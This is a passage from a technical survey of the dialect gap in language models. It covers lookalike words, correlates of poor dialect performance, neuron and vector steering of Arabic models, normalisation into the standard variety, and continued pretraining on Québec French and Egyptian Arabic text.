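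A dialect's resemblance to the standard language can also mislead a model. When the two use the same written word with different meanings, the model sees it mostly in its standard sense during training, so it tends to choose that sense unless the context strongly suggests the other. Malay and Indonesian, two closely related standard languages, also share such words. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) cites *polisi*, which means "police" in Indonesian and "policy" in Malay.

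In Bavarian, *dozwischn* means "in between" (German *dazwischen*), but the similar-looking *dawischn* means "to catch". Litschko and colleagues asked nine open models to sort their 100,000 word pairs into translations, inflected forms of translations and unrelated words. The best, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, reached an F1 of 0.567. A program that always answered "unrelated" got 0.300, and a simple statistical model that looked only at spelling got 0.364. Adding sentences that used the Bavarian word helped the models translate it into German but made them worse at sorting the pairs. The models had most trouble telling direct translations from inflected forms, so misleading resemblance does not fully explain the low scores.

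Models may read dialect words as their standard lookalikes. This explanation is plausible and individual examples support it, but nobody has yet established how much of the dialect gap it causes. Tests of false friends between languages don't settle the question either. In *When Similar Means Different* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus mistook most false friends between Arabic and Hebrew for words with a shared meaning. But it also mistook most genuine cognates for false friends, so resemblance alone does not explain its answers.

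*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of Arabic language technology, reports that models trained on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) news kept failing on constructions that MSA does not have, even after fine-tuning on dialect. The researchers had assumed that MSA resources would carry over to the dialects with some adaptation. The retrospective concludes that the shared name and script confuse as much as they help.

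### What predicts the size of the gap

Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, made the first broad study of what goes along with the gap. They evaluated machine translation for 30 dialects of seven languages and speech recognition for 33 dialects of seven languages, using systems from Google, Meta, OpenAI and the University of Helsinki. They then compared each dialect's performance, relative to the best-performing or standard variety, with its speakers' wealth and numbers and with its similarity to that variety. The table shows correlations with performance, so a positive number means that a higher value went with better results:

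| Factor | Translation from dialect into English | Translation from English into dialect | Multilingual speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of vocabulary | 0.69* | 0.48* | 0.70* |
| Similarity of vowels | – | – | 0.49* |
| Total wealth (GDP) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Wealth per person | 0.31* | 0.16 | −0.44* |
| Population | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Human Development Index | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.23 |

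Kantharuban and colleagues found that a dialect's similarity in vocabulary to the standard variety predicted model performance in every case they tested, while wealth and population did not do so consistently. Speech recognition was actually worse for dialects from richer countries. They attribute these results to the absence of dialects from the training data, which makes performance on a dialect depend on how closely it resembles the standard.

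The correlation for translation into dialect is the least informative. A system that always writes the standard language will score higher on dialects that share more words with that language, even if it knows nothing about the dialects. Translation from dialect tests understanding, and there the correlation was stronger, although the paper's text reports the reverse. More than half of the dialects in the translation test were Arabic. The economic figures are for whole countries, so they are a poor guide to the people who speak one dialect.

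Later work supports the role of distance. The losses in the Vietnamese test closely followed distance, and Khalak and colleagues found a similar pattern with geography. Kanjirangat and colleagues turned to tokenisation and prediction because economic and social factors had given inconsistent results. They measured how efficiently a model predicts a text compared with its English translation. This measure was a better guide than the number of tokens to how well models sort texts by topic.

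### Why more text is not enough

Scarcity of dialect text does not seem to be the whole explanation, because adding more does not close the gap by a predictable amount. Kantharuban and colleagues fine-tuned two translation systems on 30 different amounts of dialect data. Vernacular Malay improved steeply in Helsinki's OpusMT but hardly at all in Meta's system. With the same Low German data, OpusMT improved at translating into English but stayed poor at translating into Low German. In some cases a small amount of data closed the gap completely.

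They also argue that more general training data widens the gap, because Mandarin dialects scored about the same in the two weaker systems but diverged in Google's stronger one. This evidence is weaker because the systems differ in more than their data.

Regional differences in Spanish do not depend only on the amount of text, as Kawasaki's results for Chile showed. The kind of training data also matters. When Kantharuban and colleagues fine-tuned speech recognisers on people reading prepared sentences in Bengali, Georgian and Tamil, almost all of the improvement was on other scripted recordings, and OpenAI's Whisper sometimes became worse at ordinary conversation.

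### Why multilingual scores hide the problem

Developers usually count a language as supported once a model does well on a test in that language, and the test is nearly always in the standard variety. Faisal and colleagues point out that large multilingual benchmarks such as XTREME and XGLUE, which guided much of the field's progress, largely ignore other varieties. A model's Arabic score can therefore keep rising through gains in Modern Standard Arabic alone.

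Developers often judge a training data filter by whether the resulting model scores higher on benchmarks. If the benchmarks contain no dialect, a filter can remove it without lowering the model's score. Deas and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why all 12 collections contain so little African American English, though they did not test this explanation.

A model's support for even the standard language can be weaker than claimed. Kanjirangat and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's tokeniser breaks many Arabic and Hindi characters into separate bytes because its vocabulary has no tokens for them. They warn that lists of supported languages can hide such mismatches.

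### Which causes have the best evidence

The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence shows that they contribute to the dialect gap, starting with the strongest:

| Cause | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the standard | Larger losses for more distant dialects in translation, speech recognition and Vietnamese tasks | That distance itself, and not something that goes with it, causes the loss |
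| Too little dialect text | Tiny shares of African American English in open collections; gains from added dialect data in some systems | That commercial collections are similar; how much text a given dialect needs |
| Filtering | Lower scores for African American English from 13 of 16 filters; heavy losses from one list of banned words | How much better a model would be without the filters |
| Reward models | Less accurate judgement of rule-made African American English | That this makes chatbots worse in dialect or less likely to write it |
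| Uneven splitting of words | More tokens per word in African American English | That this causes mistakes, since splitting every text into characters did not close the gap |

Misleading resemblance is hard to place because no study has isolated it, and it may account for part of the effect of distance. The stages also affect one another. Developers usually filter text before they build a tokeniser's list of tokens from it, so a spelling that the filters remove is unlikely to get its own token.

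Separating the causes would require training the same model several times and changing one step each time, for example by keeping the pages a filter would have removed. *The Dialect Tax* trained no models and proposes controlled training experiments as the next step.

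## How models represent dialects internally, and steering them without retraining

GPT-4o eventually wrote Egyptian Arabic when a user insisted, so it evidently could already write the dialect. Researchers have started studying how trained models represent dialects internally, and whether they can make a model use dialect more without changing its weights.

### Dialect in a model's hidden states

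A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes a new list of several thousand numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token.

*The Dialect Tax* reports that a simple classifier could tell from a model's hidden state whether a ReDial reasoning problem was in African American English or standard English. It was right at least 99 per cent of the time for all nine models, against 50 per cent for guessing. The two versions of a text had similar hidden states in the middle layers and less similar ones near the output, where the model selects words. Similar hidden states did not guarantee similar answers. In the final layer, the dialect problems were closer to the standard originals than translations into other languages were, yet the models answered fewer dialect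 problems correctly than translated ones.

*Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* found no sign that Arabic models convert dialect into MSA internally, a step that would explain why they reply in MSA. The researchers took 400 travel sentences in each of 26 varieties and compared how well each token's hidden state matched its own variety with how well it matched each of the other 25. Another variety was the better match in about 30 per cent of comparisons, and this share hardly changed from layer to layer. If the models were converting dialect into MSA, MSA would attract far more than its share of these matches, but no variety attracted much more than one in 26. The same test on clearly distinct languages produced a spike in the middle layers, so it can detect a pull towards another language.

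The two main models in that study, BLOOM and mGPT, are several years old, and the researchers call their findings exploratory. The researchers also cite evidence that too much overlap between a dialect and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) holds back dialect output, and that separating them during fine-tuning improves it. MSA may therefore interfere with the dialects without the model converting them into MSA.

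A classifier can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. To find out whether a model uses its information about dialect, researchers have to change its internal values and see whether the reply changes.

### Neurons that respond to a dialect

In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026), Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues did this with two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B from Saudi Arabia and Fanar-1-9B from Qatar. They first looked for *neurons*, units that each output one number per token, and counted a neuron as active when that number was positive.

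They ran travel sentences through the models in MSA and the dialects of Cairo, Rabat, Beirut, Aleppo, Doha and Riyadh. For each neuron, they recorded *p*ₖ, the share of tokens in variety *k* on which it was active. Dividing each *p*ₖ by the sum over all seven varieties gives proportions *q*ₖ that add up to 1. The neuron's *entropy* is then

*H* = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ.

Low entropy means that a neuron responds mainly to one or a few varieties. A neuron that is equally active in all seven varieties has the highest possible entropy, ln 7, or 1.95. If a neuron is active on 60 per cent of the Cairo tokens and 5 per cent of the tokens in each of the other varieties, its proportions are 0.67 for Cairo and 0.056 for each of the rest, and its entropy is 1.23.

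Elozeiri and colleagues kept the neurons that were in the lowest 1 per cent for entropy and in the top 5 per cent for activity in at least one variety. This left between 677 and 3,604 neurons per dialect, under 1 per cent of the total. To steer the model, they multiplied the output *a* of each neuron selected for the target dialect by a fixed factor while the model wrote its reply:

*a*(new) = *αa*.

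The best factor was 2 for ALLaM and 4 for Fanar. Larger factors made the text less fluent and coherent. Turning down the MSA neurons, or those of competing dialects, did not consistently help.

The selected neurons are mostly near the end of the models. The last three of ALLaM's 32 layers accounted for 69.5 per cent of the selections, and the last five of Fanar's 42 for 50.6 per cent. This suggests that the neurons are more involved in choosing words for the reply than in reading the spelling of the input.

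The dialects also shared many of these neurons with each other but few with MSA. The average overlap between two dialects was 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 between a dialect and MSA. Overlap here is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. The low overlap with MSA is consistent with the heavy overlap in whole hidden states, because the selection picks out the few neurons that distinguish one variety from another.

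### Computing and adding a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers, as long as a hidden state, that researchers add to a model's hidden states to shift its output. To make one for a dialect, Elozeiri and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in the dialect (*d*ᵢ) and one in MSA (*m*ᵢ). They put each sentence where the model's own reply would go and averaged the hidden states of its tokens at one layer, which gives *h*(*d*ᵢ) and *h*(*m*ᵢ). With *N* pairs, the vector is

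*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*d*ᵢ) − *h*(*m*ᵢ)].

Both sentences in a pair have the same topic, so subtracting one from the other largely removes it, and averaging over thousands of pairs removes most of what is peculiar to single sentences. What remains is the typical difference between the dialect and MSA. During generation, the researchers added a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at the same layer:

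*h*(new) = *h* + *βv*.

If the average difference in a two-number hidden state were (3, 0), steering with a strength *β* of 2 would add 6 to the first number and leave the second unchanged. Later layers then process the altered state as usual.

The researchers had 12,000 sentence pairs each for Cairo, Rabat, Beirut and Doha, and 2,000 each for Riyadh and Aleppo. For Cairo, 4,000 pairs gave almost the same vector as 12,000. The best layers for steering were in the middle of the models, around layer 20, well before the layers that held most of the selected neurons. ALLaM needed steering for only the first 10 to 20 tokens and then continued in dialect without it, while Fanar needed it for longer.

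To see how much of a steering vector the selected neurons could reproduce, Elozeiri and colleagues calculated the *coverage*. They projected the vector onto the space of changes that those neurons can make to the hidden state, and divided the squared length of the projection by the squared length of the whole vector:

*ρ* = ‖proj(*v*)‖² / ‖*v*‖².

The selected neurons' coverage ranged from 5 per cent for Riyadh in Fanar to 21 per cent for Cairo in ALLaM, but most of this would be expected by chance. In ALLaM, the selected neurons covered 15.0 per cent on average, compared with 11.4 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In Fanar, the averages were 7.5 and 4.2 per cent. For Rabat in ALLaM, the random neurons covered almost as much as the selected ones (18.9 and 19.3 per cent). So the selected neurons represent a small part of what separates a dialect from MSA, and the rest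 is spread across many other units.

### What 7,200 rated replies showed

Elozeiri and colleagues tested both methods on prompts in Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian Arabic. For each dialect and model, they collected 300 replies without steering, 300 with neuron steering and 300 with vector steering, 7,200 in all. Two annotators per dialect, who did not know which model had written a reply, rated it from 1 to 5. The table shows average ratings for how authentic the dialect was and how coherent the reply was:

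| Model and dialect | Authenticity, no steering | Authenticity, neurons | Authenticity, vector | Coherence, no steering | Coherence, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
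| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Vector steering made the dialect more authentic in seven of the eight cases, usually by more than a point, but had no effect on Saudi in Fanar. Neuron steering helped a little with Egyptian and Moroccan and hardly at all with the other two.

The methods differed most when the prompt was in MSA. Neuron steering then produced no dialect, while vector steering still did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, rated ALLaM's authenticity at 4.1 for Egyptian and 4.0 for Moroccan, but only 2.6 for Saudi and 2.3 for Qatari. Fanar scored no higher than 2.2 for any dialect. The two methods may differ because multiplying the output of a barely active neuron leaves it barely active, whereas adding a vector changes the hidden state whatever the prompt.

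Strong steering can also damage the text. In Fanar's Moroccan replies, coherence fell from 3.7 to 2.5 and fluency from 3.9 to 2.2, even though the researchers steered only the first 30 tokens. A likely reason, described in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026), is that a large shift may bring a hidden state into the right region for the desired language but degrade the other information it holds. Researchers therefore try to make smaller shifts or intervene in only a few layers or neurons.

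Automatic scores did not detect this damage. Gemini rated the coherence of Fanar's Moroccan replies 4.1 with steering and 3.9 without. ADI2, which measures how dialectal a reply is and whether it is in the right country's Arabic, often kept rising at higher steering strengths while Gemini's ratings fell. A reply can also be authentic but fail the task. When asked in Moroccan to rephrase "Could you discount this to twenty dollars, please?", the steered ALLaM repeated the sentence almost word for word.

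The paper also tested a prompt telling the models to answer entirely in the target dialect. Gemini's average score for fluency, coherence and authenticity was slightly higher with this prompt than with vector steering for ALLaM in three of the four dialects, but lower for Fanar in all four. The prompt had the higher ADI2 score in six of the eight model-dialect pairs. The human annotators did not rate any prompted replies, so there is no human comparison between prompting and steering.

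These results show that the models have learned some dialect that they don't use by default. The instruction raised Fanar's ADI2 score for Egyptian from 0.02 to 0.38, and ALLaM's from 0.31 to 0.63. But Fanar's score for Saudi stayed below 0.03 with either method. It may have learned too little Saudi Arabic for a prompt or a vector to bring out.

### Steering in English and other languages

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies vector steering to six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English and had a Gemini model translate them into standard English. They gave each model the start of a tweet and two ways to finish it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

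The researchers used *causal tracing* to choose which layers to steer, instead of trying every layer. They added random noise to the model's representation of the dialect features in a sentence, then restored the original hidden state one layer at a time. If restoring a layer moved the model towards the dialect ending, that layer probably helps it match the user's variety. They steered the four layers with the strongest effect, and the most influential one hardest.

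Steering raised the share of dialect openings for which the models chose the dialect ending from 30–44 per cent to 50–66 per cent, a gain of 18 to 24 points. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on matching dialect continuations raised it by 6 to 12 points. For standard openings, steering changed the share of standard endings by at most three points, and it changed scores on general knowledge and maths tests by at most 2.5. However, one model, Phi-3, became noticeably worse at predicting standard English, with perplexity up 19 per cent.

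Steering affected how the models judged text as well as how they continued it. Phi-4 gave the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the same sentiment label, such as positive or negative, 74 per cent of the time without steering and 86 per cent with it.

Three native speakers then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73 per cent of cases and the unsteered version in 10 per cent. They called the steered text exaggerated 5 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the unsteered text. The three were members of the research team. All the material came from tweets, so the result may not hold for other kinds of writing.

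Changing the register of a reply is a related problem, since dialect often goes with informal writing. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of steered texts in nine languages stayed in their original language. Most of the others switched to English, and switches were more common when steering towards informality, so a vector meant to make a reply more casual can also change its language.

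### Rewriting dialect in the standard first

Normalisation changes the model's input and leaves its internal values alone. A translation program, or the model itself, rewrites the user's message in the standard variety, and the model answers the rewritten version. If the user wants a reply in dialect, the answer then has to be translated.

*Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) uses a prompt that names the dialect, gives a few example translations and asks for only the MSA version. In one Egyptian example, the greeting *ʿāmil ēh yā Ḥāzim?* ("How are you doing, Hazem?") becomes *kayfa ḥāluka yā Ḥāzim?*, and the casual "I need to sit down with you" becomes its formal equivalent.

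Rules can help with regular differences in grammar. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) tested four ways of turning regional Greek proverbs into Standard Modern Greek. About 90 per cent of the time, native speakers preferred the output of GPT-4o with three examples and a set of rules.

Normalising dialect into the standard variety helps most clearly when the next step is a system trained on standard text. In *ViDia2Std* (2026), normalising Vietnamese dialect before translating it into English improved the results of every translation system tested. But some individual translations got worse, even when the standard rewrite was perfect.

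The gains are less certain when a model has to answer questions. Machine translation into English raised scores on Altakrori and colleagues' exam questions almost as much in MSA as in dialect, so the gap between the two shrank only from 4.2 to 3.9 points. ALLaM and Fanar, which were built for Arabic, gained only 1.3 and 1.8 points on the dialect questions. The gains also depended on the translator, and MADLAD, an open translation model, brought no significant improvement on the MSA questions.

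Translating the dialect questions into MSA helped only slightly, but this is weak evidence against normalisation. The questions were translated through English, so errors from both steps could accumulate. On ReDial, Lin and colleagues had the model do the rephrasing itself, which needs no separate translator, but this did not close the gap either.

Normalisation also moves the problem of understanding dialect from the model to the translator. If the translator translates the Mainz word for a pickled cucumber as a kind of sausage, the model can't recover the meaning, because it never receives the original word.

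Even an accurate rewrite loses social cues. Lutgen and colleagues point out that people express who they are and where they belong through their choice of words and spellings, and that rewriting text in a formal standard erases this. An assistant that receives only "How are you, Hazem?" in formal Arabic is missing a cue that the message was friendly and may reply too stiffly.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect datasets, recommends keeping the original spelling, the normalised version and the rules that link them. In its example, the Gulf Arabic form *chinna* is normalised to *kinna*. The *ch* shows how the speaker pronounces the word, and nobody can restore it from *kinna* alone, because other words have a *k* in both versions. A chatbot could likewise give the model both the original message and the normalised version.

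### Prompting, normalisation and steering compared

| | Prompting | Normalisation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | An instruction, perhaps with examples | A translator that understands the dialect | Access to the model's internal values, and paired sentences |
| Added running cost | A slightly longer input | An extra translation or a longer answer | Almost none per token |
| Variety of the reply | Dialect, if the model follows the instruction | Standard, unless translated back | Dialect |
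| Main risk | The model ignores the instruction or drifts back | Lost meaning and tone | Less fluent or coherent text |

Steering takes little extra computation. On ALLaM, Elozeiri and colleagues found no measurable slowdown per token, although steered replies were about 17 per cent longer and took correspondingly longer to write. The main obstacle is access. Developers can steer their own models and anyone can steer an open one, but users of commercial chatbots usually can't steer them. Each dialect also needs its own vector, and many dialects lack the paired sentences needed to compute one.

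An explicit instruction is the sensible first choice for getting replies in dialect, since it matched steering on ALLaM and needs no preparation. Steering is worth the effort when a model mostly fails to follow the instruction, as Fanar often did, provided that native speakers check the results for fluency. Normalisation suits tasks where the variety of the reply doesn't matter, such as sorting messages by topic or translating them into another language. It is a poor choice for idioms and local words, where the translator is likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

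## Continued pretraining on regional text

*Continued pretraining* means training a finished model further on raw text in the target variety. It is meant to teach the model something new, whereas prompts and steering vectors can bring out only what the model has already learned.

### How the method works

The model learns to predict the next token, as in its original pretraining, so the text needs no labels or example answers. Developers collect whatever speakers have written or said, such as forum posts, novels, song lyrics and video transcripts. This training is often one stage of a longer process, as in *DiaLLM* (2026), which starts with a million words of each regional variety of English.

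Training every weight takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Developers therefore often freeze the original weights and train a LoRA adapter instead. For a large matrix of weights *W*, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant:

*W*(new) = *W* + *γAB*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *A* and *B* are each 16 numbers wide, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. Small updates also limit how much training on a small collection of text can damage what the model learned earlier.

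But adapters also learn less. Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026), in *AQL-Lite*, measured the difference for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) by training Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 5 billion tokens in several ways. The table shows the average score on four Arabic tests:

| Weights trained | Hours on eight processors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9 |
| LoRA adapters only | 17 | 70.2 |
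| Adapters, the last eight of 48 layers, and the token table | 63 | 73.2 |
| All | 121 | 73.6 |

Training only the adapters gave half the gain of full training in 14 per cent of the time. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

The choice of text mattered as much as the choice of weights. A billion tokens of raw Arabic web text left the average unchanged at 66.8, while a billion tokens of cleaned text raised it to 70.3. One cleaning step discarded every document that a classifier labeled as dialect. Anyone teaching a model a dialect has to clean the text without that step.

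A model uses the same weights for all its abilities, so training it on one kind of text can make it worse at others, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers check for it by giving the model the same standard-language tests before and after training, and by measuring how well it predicts standard-language text held out of the training data. A common remedy is *replay*, mixing some of the kind of text the model originally learned from into the new training data.

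### A first attempt in Québec

Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, adapted three models to Québec French with 86.57 million tokens. Similar projects for other languages have used hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions. About 60 per cent of the text was formal, drawn from Wikipedia articles about Québec, books from 1800 to 1960, and the newspaper *Le Soleil*. The rest came from two web forums, comments on Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and transcribed interviews. The researchers trained LoRA adapters containing under 1 per cent of each model's weights and tested the models on four Québec French tasks and four general French ones.

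The table shows the changes after six passes through the text:

| Model | Québec tasks, average change | General French tasks, average change | Reading comprehension, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM, 1.35 billion parameters | +4.5 | +3.5 | 50.8 → 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | +1.2 | −8.0 | 50.3 → 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | +1.7 | +13.0 | 40.2 → 38.2 |

Reading comprehension fell in all three models, which the researchers attribute to the lack of questions and answers in the training text. They conclude that the method works if the model is large enough to learn a dialect without losing what it had already learned.

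The averages are weak support for that conclusion. Nearly all of CroissantLLM's gain on the Québec tasks came from one test of whether sentences are grammatical, while its score on Québec idioms fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The scores are *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 score over all the possible answers. On a test with ten options, a program that always picks the same option gets an F1 of about 18 out of 100 for that option and 0 for the other nine, which averages to 1.8. CroissantLLM may therefore have been repeating one answer. Llama-3.1 scored exactly 32.44 on choosing the correct sentence from a pair, both before and after training, which is also the score for always giving the same answer. Such results reflect the models' trouble with the question format more than their French.

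### Thirty million tokens each

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, three of the same researchers, ran a controlled study with the same collection of text. They adapted nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: CroissantLLM, three Llama models and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Apart from one run that tested the effect of doubling the amount of text, each run used exactly 30 million tokens, so any difference between two runs of the same model came from the kind of text. They repeated each run three times and again trained only LoRA adapters.

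They took a model's answer to be the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability, after adjusting for length. This largely avoids the format problem, but the scores are therefore not comparable with those from 2025.

Each Québec test had a standard French counterpart. For idioms, the researchers used Beauchemin and colleagues' Québec and metropolitan expressions. For grammar, they used 1,761 sentence pairs based on official Québec guidance and 255 standard French pairs. They also used four other standard French tests, including one on reading comprehension, to check for forgetting.

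CroissantLLM, a bilingual French and English model, gained the most, so the researchers tested it on the full range of mixtures:

| Training text | Québec idioms | Reading comprehension | Perplexity on Québec text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 56.2 | 17.24 |
| All formal | 35.7 | 37.7 | 15.63 |
| 75% formal | 33.9 | 40.2 | 15.79 |
| Half formal, half informal | 33.7 | 40.8 | 15.99 |
| 25% formal | 32.2 | 41.7 | 16.30 |
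| All informal | 28.2 | 38.9 | 23.19 |
| Half and half, 60 million tokens | 33.8 | 43.5 | 15.67 |

The idiom score rose by 8.2 points with formal text but by only 0.7 with informal text. Doubling the mixed text to 60 million tokens added 0.1 points. The grammar score stayed between 88.5 and 91.0 for every mixture.

To find out which sources mattered, the researchers removed one genre at a time from the full mixture and replaced it with text from the others. Without the books, the idiom score fell from 33.7 to 28.3, which erased most of the gain. Removing Wikipedia, a source twice as large, left the score almost unchanged at 33.8. Removing the forums and social media raised it slightly, to 34.9.

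The amount of literature doesn't fully explain the scores, though. The 60-million-token mixture should have contained about 9 million tokens of literature, as much as the all-formal run, but it scored 1.9 points lower. The extra informal text may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

Informal text was worse than useless for most of the other models. The table shows how each model's score on Québec idioms changed:

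| Model | Before training | Change, formal text | Change, informal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | +0.6 | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 31.9 | +1.4 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7 | +1.4 | −4.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 |

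Training on Québec forum posts and comments lowered the score on Québec idioms in eight of the nine models but raised the score on metropolitan French idioms in all nine, by 5 points on average. A developer who tested only on standard French would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers suggest that older books contain more of the traditional expressions in the test. The test's Québec expressions come mostly from a dictionary and a book of proverbs, which favors a model trained on nineteenth-century novels. Training on forum text may teach a model current slang that the test doesn't cover. So the study is good evidence that genre matters, but it does not show that informal text is a poor source of everyday Québec French.

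### What the models forgot

CroissantLLM's reading comprehension score fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text, the mixture that helped most with idioms. The test has only 178 yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would score about 50, so the model was barely above chance before this training. Always giving the same answer would score about 33, so the drop may reflect a growing tendency to repeat one answer as well as a loss of comprehension.

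Khan and colleagues partly recovered the loss through replay, replacing half of the 30 million tokens with standard French. Reading comprehension rose from 40.8 to 50.1, and the score on Québec idioms did not fall. A mixture of French and English worked as well as French alone. But the score for judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell from 50.8 to 43.1. Because these changes went in opposite directions, the average of the four standard French tests stayed at about 39, compared with 41.9 before continued pretraining.

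### Why perplexity misled

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text on average, is a convenient way to judge continued pretraining. It requires only some unseen text in the variety, whereas a test of idioms takes months to build. In the Québec study, perplexity sometimes agreed with the idiom score. As the share of formal text fell from 100 to 25 per cent, perplexity got steadily worse and so did the idiom score.

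When the researchers removed the books, CroissantLLM's perplexity on Québec text improved from 15.91 to 10.46, its best result, but its idiom score dropped to 28.3, almost the lowest. Khan and colleagues explain that literature has a dense and varied vocabulary, so leaving it out made the text easier to predict. They had set aside 5 per cent of each source for measuring perplexity. If the books were also missing from that sample, the two perplexity figures come from different texts, and the lower one is not evidence of learning. A change in the test sample could also explain why perplexity rose to 23.19 after training on informal text, since forum posts with irregular spelling are hard to predict.

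Even on a fixed sample, perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model has learned regional idioms, because it averages over every token and most tokens are ordinary words. If one token in a thousand belongs to a regional expression, and training cuts the loss on those tokens from 8 to 2 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.006 nats and perplexity by 0.6 per cent. A slight improvement on common words would lower perplexity more.

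Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, found a similar mismatch. They continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on mostly standard German, Italian and Arabic web text, adding random spelling errors in some runs. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal values, using only standard-language examples, and tested them on dialects. In one task, identifying what someone was asking a voice assistant to do, accuracy on German dialects rose from 61.1 to 65.4 per cent after training on clean text and to 71.2 per cent after training on misspelled text.

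When models were trained further on misspelled text, their gains on dialect tasks were closely related to how similar their representations of dialect and standard sentences had become (a correlation of 0.81), but not to how much better they had become at predicting text (0.01). The approach needs no dialect text, so it could suit dialects with very little written text. But Srivastava and Chiang tested classification, so their results do not show whether the models would reply any better to dialect speakers.

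### Why stronger models gained little

In the Québec study, the weakest model improved most after training on formal text, while the two strongest got worse. Khan and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned much of what was in the collection, and that 30 million tokens were too few to change them. These models still had room to improve, since even the best scored only 39.1 on the idioms. The collection probably contained few of the idioms they had not learned, some of them only once or twice.

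The pattern also depends heavily on one model. Without CroissantLLM, the changes with formal text range from −2.2 to +1.5, which is weak evidence for a rule. Even so, the controlled study is a better guide than the 2025 study, which found the largest benefits in the largest model but relied on scores that the question format had distorted. In the controlled study, Qwen2.5 14B without any extra training scored higher on Québec idioms than all nine models did after training.

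These results all come from models of at most 14 billion parameters, trained with one adapter setting on no more than 60 million tokens. Khan and colleagues note that this setting makes small updates and may underestimate what larger models could gain. Commercial models may have less to gain, since the best of them already did well on the same expressions in Beauchemin and colleagues' tests.

The Québec studies also tested only understanding, so they do not show whether training on Québec text makes a model write Québec French or keeps it from drifting into the standard variety, as GPT-4o did in Egyptian Arabic.

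### Arabic models for one country

Researchers have used far more text to build Arabic models for particular countries. For the Egyptian models in *Nile-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) collected 1.15 billion words, 829 million of them from transcripts of audio and video. Egyptians often write their dialect in Latin letters and numerals, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude convert some of the text to that script, producing 255 million words. They trained LoRA adapters on Google's Gemma 3, then fine-tuned the models on 1.85 million instructions and finished with preference training.

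El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) built a different model with almost the same name, *NileChat*, for Egypt and Morocco. They had too little real dialect text, so they generated more with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model. It translated 5.5 million English educational texts into each dialect and wrote stories, reviews and conversations in the voices of invented people, whose values came from surveys of Egyptians and Moroccans. The researchers then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B on a 98.57-billion-word mix of this text with MSA, English, French, maths and code, which they added to limit forgetting.

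The table compares the finished models with the ordinary chat versions of the models they started from:

| Model | Test | Starting model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nile-Chat 12B | Egyptian exam questions | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Nile-Chat 12B | Choosing how an Egyptian text continues | 49.5 | 64.0 |
| Nile-Chat 12B | The same, in Latin letters | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| NileChat 3B | Egyptian exam questions | 43.4 | 57.6 |
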